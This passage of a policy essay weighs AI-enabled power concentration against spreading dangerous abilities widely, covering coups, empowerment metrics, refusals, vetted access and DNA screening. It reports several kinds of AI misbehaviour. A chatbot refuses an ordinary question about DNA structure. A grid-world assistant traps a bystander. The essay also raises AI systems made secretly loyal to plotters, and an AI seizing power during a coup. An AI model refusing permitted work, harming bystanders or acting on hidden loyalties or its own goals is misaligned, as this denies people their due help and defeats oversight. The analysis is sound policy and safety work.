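Rummel's earlier total was 174 million. He raised it to 262 million by adding 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had previously counted as zero, and 50 million deaths under colonial rule. These two revisions account for a third of the final figure. He also admitted that his numbers for Mexico were little more than informed guesses. His definition is broader than that of genocide, so the 262 million is not a count of genocide victims. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff reviewed his work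 critically in 1996 and returned to the difference between the two definitions two decades later.

The Chinese famine also matters to the dispute over secure rulers. Herd argues that bad management has killed many more people under dictatorships than malice has, and cites Mao's campaign against sparrows as an example of incompetence. An honest AI could have prevented most of the famine deaths if Mao's government didn't understand what it was doing, but better advice would have saved few people if the government understood and carried on.

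Figures for private killing are even rougher. *When Only Government Has Guns*, an article in Gun Digest, which has an obvious interest in the subject, reports that the century's wars killed almost twice as many people as ordinary criminals did. Combined with Rummel's figures, that implies roughly 20 to 25 million criminal murders, about a tenth of his total for governments. Even if that ratio is wrong by a factor of two or three, governments still killed more people than criminals did.

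But governments had armies, prisons and control of the food supply, while murderers mostly had knives and guns, so the comparison can't show what private individuals would do with the same means. It also leaves out the people whom police forces and public health systems saved. Comparing governments with one another is fairer. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994), quoted in *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel*, concludes that governments kill less when their power is divided, checked and balanced. cousin_it makes a similar point about India, saying that regular famines stopped there at independence.

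This is good evidence against an unchecked ruler, but not much evidence for or against arming individuals. Democracies divide power among voters, courts, legislatures and the press, and none of these gets the means to kill millions. Indians gained the power to vote out their government without each gaining a weapon. People can therefore accept Rummel's conclusion and still want to keep the most destructive abilities out of private hands.

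The killings Rummel counted also fall under the additive form of the asymmetry argument, since humanity survived them and its population grew. The closest historical case to ruin is nuclear war, and governments created that danger too. They held 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, while Bostrom writes that no private group is believed ever to have had one.

### How AI could make coups easier

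The people who concentrate power may not be the ones who end up with it. Bostrom notes that the plotters in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Even without a coup, rulers die and others replace them. If a new ruler takes over every 20 years and each has a 1% chance of being ruinous, the chance of at least one ruinous ruler over 1,000 years is 39%. Herd avoids this problem by imagining a ruler who stays in power for centuries, but then nobody can replace a bad one.

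Coups have been hard because they take many people. If a plotter needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 50% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about one in a million. But real commanders watch one another and try to end up on the winning side, so a plotter who looks certain to win may get everybody's support. Researchers therefore model coups as coordination games, according to the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*. If AI systems replaced the commanders and obeyed the plotter, the plotter would no longer depend on the commanders' support. Democratic safeguards, such as professional norms and the power of many officials to block a decision, would lose much of their force because they work only when a plotter needs people to cooperate.

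In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes three ways someone might gain control of enough military AI to seize power. A government might train the systems to obey its leader instead of the law. A company might secretly make its systems loyal to its executives, and later systems could inherit that loyalty. Or a country with a large lead in hacking might take over another country's systems. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but Hadshar worries that this record depended on conditions that AI could remove.

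Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Governments now have selfish reasons to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes and can rebel. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, those reasons would weaken. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines voters who keep getting richer and go on electing whoever offers them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. Free AI models would only partly prevent this because, as *Extreme power concentration* points out, running them on a large scale still requires chips and data centers that a few companies control.

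These scenarios depend on AI that can do most human work reliably, and Hadshar acknowledges that competition between companies might keep strong AI widely available. Even so, the scenarios weaken the case for concentrating power on purpose. The 1% in the table describes an ordinary person who happens to gain power, but a coup selects for people who want power badly and will break the law to get it. A coup might also increase the danger from AI itself. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it, so a system with its own goals could seize power instead.

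It is also unclear who would keep dangerous AI out of other hands. A reader of Herd's 2024 post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* thought AI companies would not try to block one another, because that would be risky and probably illegal. Herd now expects the sitting US president to decide when access has become too dangerous.

### Requiring several people to agree

A small group with great power can be much safer or much more dangerous than a single ruler, depending on how many members must agree to use it. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of being ruinous, the top of Herd's range. A single ruler would then pose a 10% risk. With a group of five, the risk is 41% if any member can act alone, 0.9% if a majority must agree, and 1 in 100,000 if all five must agree.

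The figures hold only if the members are independent, and people who reach the top together often share a background or owe one another favors. One member might also get rid of the others. Requiring everyone to agree also lets a single member block an urgent and necessary act. Still, *Extreme power concentration* proposes similar checks, including requiring several people to authorize major actions, building AI that follows the law over its operator's orders, and using audits to expose attempts to take control.

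Mark Zuckerberg would spread power much further. In the August 2026 essay for Meta, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win even when they were in the wrong, he argues, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now. The example works because a judge hears both sides before anything happens, and neither lawyer can destroy the court. Victims of a new pathogen would have no similar chance to respond before they were harmed. Zuckerberg also relies on the police and military staying ahead of criminals. But as Herd points out, anyone strong enough to prevent every large attack could probably defeat everyone else as well. The balance Zuckerberg wants would then depend on whoever had the strongest AI choosing not to overpower everyone else.

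Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control AI systems. Requiring several people to approve an AI's actions protects nobody if the AI ignores their decisions.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks Zuckerberg has also misdescribed the alternative. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he recalls how hard strategists worked to keep nuclear deterrence stable with essentially two players, and doubts anyone could do it with 8.3 billion. He wants elected, accountable governments to regulate who can use the strongest AI and for what, and does not want a single company or an unchecked government to have it. Elected governments could abuse their rules too, but voters have a better chance of correcting that while the government still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate.

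## Can individuals gain power without the means to destroy?

Most countries let almost any adult learn to drive but allow few people to buy dynamite. A similar policy for AI would let people do more for themselves while limiting their ability to harm others. It would not require a ruler with decisive power or everyone having the means to cause ruin, but somebody would have to separate the two kinds of ability.

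### Mill on the sale of poisons

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use force or law against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not reason enough, although friends may argue and plead. Under this principle, an AI could help its user take up a dangerous sport or an eccentric religion but should not help with a murder.

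Mill saw that many abilities can be used for both help and harm, and he discussed the sale of poisons as an example. He thought a ban would be right if people bought poison only to commit murder, but it would also stop them from buying it for innocent and useful purposes. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, he thought, would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred that sellers label it and record the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose. This would take an honest buyer only a few minutes and would give the police evidence if someone used the poison for murder.

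Such a record works by deterrence, so it would do little against someone who expects to die in the attack. In biology, where much knowledge is dual-use, helpful and harmful purposes can be even harder to separate than with poison.

### Empowerment as a goal for machines

Some AI researchers have tried to make empowering people a machine's goal. An assistant usually has to work out what its user wants, and it can do damage if it guesses wrong. A machine with this goal would instead try to increase what the user can do, whatever they turn out to want.

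In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world afterwards. Someone who can reliably walk into any of eight rooms has three bits of empowerment, because 2³ is 8, and someone locked in one room has zero.

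Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, extended the approach to many people at once. They wanted a measure that refers to goals and allows for human error. Their AI makes no guess about anyone's actual goals. It estimates how well each person could reach each goal on a long list of possible ones, and it scores that person's power as

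*X* = *V*₁² + *V*₂² + … + *V*ₙ².

Each *V* is the probability that the person would reach a particular goal if they had it, given their limited rationality and what other people are likely to do. Squaring *V* gives more weight to reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has an *X* of 2. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has an *X* of 1, because each outcome adds a half squared, or a quarter. The logarithm of *X* to base 2 gives the person's power in bits.

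The AI then combines everybody's scores into one number:

*U* = −(1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + … )¹·¹.

The term 1/*X* is large for people who can do little. It falls by 0.5 when someone with one goal they are certain to achieve gains another, but by only about 0.0001 when someone with 100 gains one more, so the formula favors those who have least. The minus sign makes a smaller sum count as better. The exponent of 1.1 leads the AI to prefer steady power over plenty now and scarcity later. The AI adds up *U* over future moments, giving slightly less weight to later ones. It favors actions with higher totals but doesn't always choose the highest, as a precaution against flaws in the measure.

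### One person's power over another

Suppose Ann and Ben can each reach four goals with certainty. The AI could give Ann a tool that lets her reach more goals but also lets her hinder Ben.

| Ann's goals | Ben's goals | Sum of 1/*X* | Total power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.458 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.501 | 0.997 |

If Ben loses one goal while Ann gains four, the total rises. If he loses two, the total falls no matter how much Ann gains, because his term alone then equals the original sum.

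Ann might also have the power to harm Ben and never use it. Suppose the tool gives her eight goals and lets her lock Ben up for good, which would leave him with one goal. The later sum is 1.125 if she locks him up and 0.375 if she doesn't. If we ignore the exponent, which hardly matters here, the AI should hand over the tool when it thinks the chance that she will lock him up is below one in six. Few people in Ben's position would accept a risk close to one in six.

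The protection also weakens as more people benefit. Heitzig and Potham chose their settings so that nobody could lose their last choice between two goals for the sake of one other person who also has two, however much that person gained. But gains for two such people can outweigh the loss. The remedy is to increase *ξ* (xi), the power to which each *X* is raised, which they set to 1. In a second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they prove that the protection holds against *k* other people if *k* is at most 2 to the power *ξ*, minus 1. To protect one person's last choice against the gains of a million others, *ξ* would have to be about 20, and the AI would then attend almost only to the people with the least power. At the original setting, the measure adds up gains and losses as the asymmetry argument does, so enough small gains can outweigh a terrible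 loss.

The AI predicts how others will behave by averaging over the goals they might have, so its estimate of how often Ann would hurt Ben depends partly on how many harmful goals its designers listed, not just on how many people have such goals. The designers must also keep counting the dead as people without options. Each person counted makes the sum larger, which lowers the score, so if the dead were left out, each death would improve the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about who counts will arise in large populations.

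The researchers expect an AI with this objective to be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves, and even more reluctant if they could harm others. They have not formally analyzed this hypothesis, and the 2026 paper leaves people's power over one another to later research. Their 2025 experiment had only one simulated human, stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside.

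### When helping one person traps another

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander. They built small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, where an assistant helps a simulated user while a second simulated person moves around nearby. Both people earn a reward for reaching a star, in some versions after touching a key. They can stand on the star together, so they have no reason to compete. They trained the assistant, which doesn't know either person's goal, to increase the user's empowerment or one of three similar measures.

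In one layout, the user started trapped in a corner. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box aside, which blocked a hallway and shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by getting out of the way. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four turns, and it learned to do this more often as training went on.

Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the key and the star. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them, all except the four where the star was in the hallway. When they instead trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before.

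We can't infer much from the 106 cases about how often real assistants would do this, because Yang and colleagues designed the basic layout to have a bottleneck. The experiment does show that empowerment can harm others even when nobody has destructive values. A personal agent could do something similar by reserving tables at three restaurants to keep its user's options open. The joint version gave no extra weight to the person with less power, so it did not test Heitzig and Potham's formula.

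### Refusals

Companies can't yet rely on such formulas, so they limit particular uses of their models. The bluntest method is to train or filter a model so it refuses dangerous requests from everyone. Many chatbots refuse to identify which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian report of an article in *TIME*. James Diggans of the synthetic DNA company Twist Bioscience found such refusals frustrating but thought they were the right decision.

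Refusals can also stop ordinary work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on the personal blog bede.im, a researcher describes how Claude Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. In September, the researcher and a colleague asked several models about a laboratory method that breaks open human cells in patient samples to make any microbial DNA easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered, and the colleague, an expert molecular biologist, scored their best reports at 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 also answered and scored 75%.

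One question and one grader aren't enough to show which model is best at biology. But in this case the refusal delayed an honest user and withheld nothing, because DeepSeek's answer was available for five cents. Refusals do more good when open-weight models are worse at the task. Refusals built into open-weight models also offer little lasting protection, since Esvelt's experiment showed how cheaply someone can retrain one.

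### Checking who is asking

In 2026 the leading AI companies began giving vetted users some kinds of help they had previously refused everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programs, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The approach resembles Mill's register of poison buyers, except that the company decides beforehand who gets access.

Computer security has the most developed system. Individuals must pass a government ID check to use OpenAI's less restricted models, and since September they have also needed a physical security key to log in (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). People who don't comply still have ordinary access to ChatGPT.

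Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic introduced in October. The lowest covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software. The middle tier adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test. The highest is for a small group of organizations that test power grids, flight systems and the like, and Anthropic reviews its applicants with the US government. Even in the middle tier, the company blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

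Anthropic tested the safeguards by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With defense access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With middle-tier access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. The safeguards therefore withhold much of the model's ability from the public, but also from many defenders Anthropic has approved.

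Vetted access has produced large benefits. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The drawbacks mainly affect small users. Approval takes a few days for the defense tier and a few weeks for the middle tier, and members generally have to let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. Individual researchers can't join the middle tier. A system like this empowers institutions more than individuals and falls short of what Zuckerberg promised.

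Biology has moved the same way. In April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to approved customers. In May it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it was extending access to US government partners and to vetted developers working on defenses against biological threats, which is a form of defensive acceleration.

An identity check establishes who somebody is, which helps against criminals who need to stay anonymous, but it reveals much less about what they intend. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, would probably have passed one. Identity checks also restrict access to an ability only until an open-weight model has it, as was true of the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders.

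### Screening orders for DNA

A person who wants to make a virus needs more than information. Many biologists get the DNA they work with from specialist companies, which can check orders for sequences associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. If they find one, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Jason Gammack, an executive at one such company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the government should make screening compulsory, an unusual request from a regulated industry. He writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the order. His argument fits Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, since one careless supplier can undo the work of all the careful ones.

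Open-weight release weakens DNA screening less than it weakens refusals or identity checks, because the supplier screens the order whichever model, if any, the customer used. AI does make screening harder, because it helps scientists design sequences that look less like anything in nature. The American standard was due to change on October 13, 2026, from screening sequences by what they resemble to screening them by what they do. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

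On November 5 the United States made screening, previously voluntary, a requirement for federally funded researchers. They must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both orders and customers. The rules will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the rules and expects them to make misuse harder, but also to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he was unsure whether the responsible agency would get enough funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

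The policy doesn't cover privately funded work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with an existing bill. That Senate bill, from January, would have the Commerce Department require screening by all gene synthesis providers, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

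### Licensing, as with explosives

Governments have long used licenses to control explosives. Under a 2002 law, almost anyone who buys commercial explosives in the United States needs a federal license or permit. The government checks applicants' backgrounds, and holders must store the material securely and keep records. These rules burden quarries and demolition companies, but most other people never notice them because they have no use for explosives. Fertilizers that can be used in bombs are much harder to license strictly because so many farmers need them.

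Requiring a license to obtain dangerous materials still works when the instructions are public, because someone who learns from a downloaded model how to build a bomb still needs the explosives. Open-weight models therefore weaken licensing less than any other limit, but licensing works only where an attack depends on something scarce, such as the material for a nuclear bomb. A cyberattack may need only software and an ordinary computer. The scarce resource is then the AI's ability, which is widely available once people can download the model.

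In June 2026 the United States came close to licensing the users of AI models. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Anthropic had already taken two models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and it then got permission to give one of them to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The company expected a wider release within weeks. Its customers depended on case-by-case approval, whereas a quarry that needs an explosives license can find out in advance whether it will qualify, because the license rests on a statute with published conditions.

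### A million false alarms

Vetting every user would produce far more false alarms than catches because dangerous people are so rare. Bostrom's freedom tags would have the same problem. Suppose 100 of an AI service's 100 million users are dangerous, and a test classifies both dangerous and harmless users correctly 99% of the time. The test would flag 99 of the dangerous users, but also 1% of the harmless ones, or about a million people. Only about one in 10,000 flagged users would be dangerous.

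A somewhat better test, with 99.9% accuracy, would still flag about 100,000 harmless users. If errors were independent, following the original test with a second, equally accurate one, applied only to the people already flagged, would leave 98 dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones. But errors tend to repeat. If one test flags a virologist because of her questions, the next will probably flag her for the same reason.

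Whether a million false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they only have to show an ID, each loses a few minutes. If an investigator spends ten hours on each case, the investigations take ten million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 5,000 people. Banning everyone flagged would exclude a million harmless people from the service to stop 99 dangerous ones.

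Even then, investigators may not reach a clear answer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed several accounts in 2026 because their activity looked like weapons research. The users had taken steps to conceal their work, but the company did not know whether any of them meant harm. One was a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal for virus research that can have legitimate purposes.

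The test flags far fewer harmless people if the company restricts a specific ability and vets only those who ask for it. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million users have a good reason to work with dangerous viruses, and that all of them apply for access, along with all 100 dangerous users. The same test still flags 99 dangerous people, but only 100 harmless ones, so almost half of those flagged are dangerous. Dangerous people who don't apply don't get the ability either. The other 99.99 million users never have to take the test, which makes this much less intrusive than mass surveillance.

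These benefits depend on how narrowly the company can define the ability. If a million people need it for honest work, the test flags 10,000 of them. A rule against ordering the DNA of a few known pathogens affects few people, while a rule against "dual-use biology" affects most of the field. One of the 100 dangerous people also still passes the test, which is a great improvement if each would kill a dozen people, but not nearly enough if any one of them could cause ruin. In that case it is safer to withhold the ability from almost everyone, including most people with honest reasons to want it.

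### Who should draw the line

AI companies currently set most of the limits themselves. They know their models best and can change a rule within days, but they also have a commercial interest in the result, since refusing too much loses customers and refusing too little may cause a scandal or worse. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, compared this to pollution, saying that companies don't get to decide how much poison may enter a child's drinking water (reported by Vesti.bg). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, also said that the company should not be the only one to decide who gets access (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Two months later, OpenAI also objected when the government chose the customers.

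Those two positions are compatible. A legislature can decide which abilities are too dangerous for general use and what an applicant has to prove, and leave companies and regulators to apply the rule. This would make it harder for officials to favor friends or punish critics than if they picked customers individually. Legislatures are slow and models change every few months, so Congress could set the general categories and let a technical agency update the details, much as the Senate bill would leave the rules for DNA suppliers to the Commerce Department.

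Mill was wary of preventive powers because almost any freedom can make some crime easier, so an official can find a reason to restrict nearly anything. His principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. A small probability of misuse may be enough to justify restricting a recipe that could kill millions, but it clearly doesn't justify restricting a question about the structure of DNA.

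Mistakes also do more harm when a rule covers everyone. The researcher whom Claude refused got an answer from another model within minutes. If a law had bound every provider to the same mistake, the researcher would have had nowhere else to ask. A legal restriction therefore needs published reasons and a quick appeal even more than a company's policy does.
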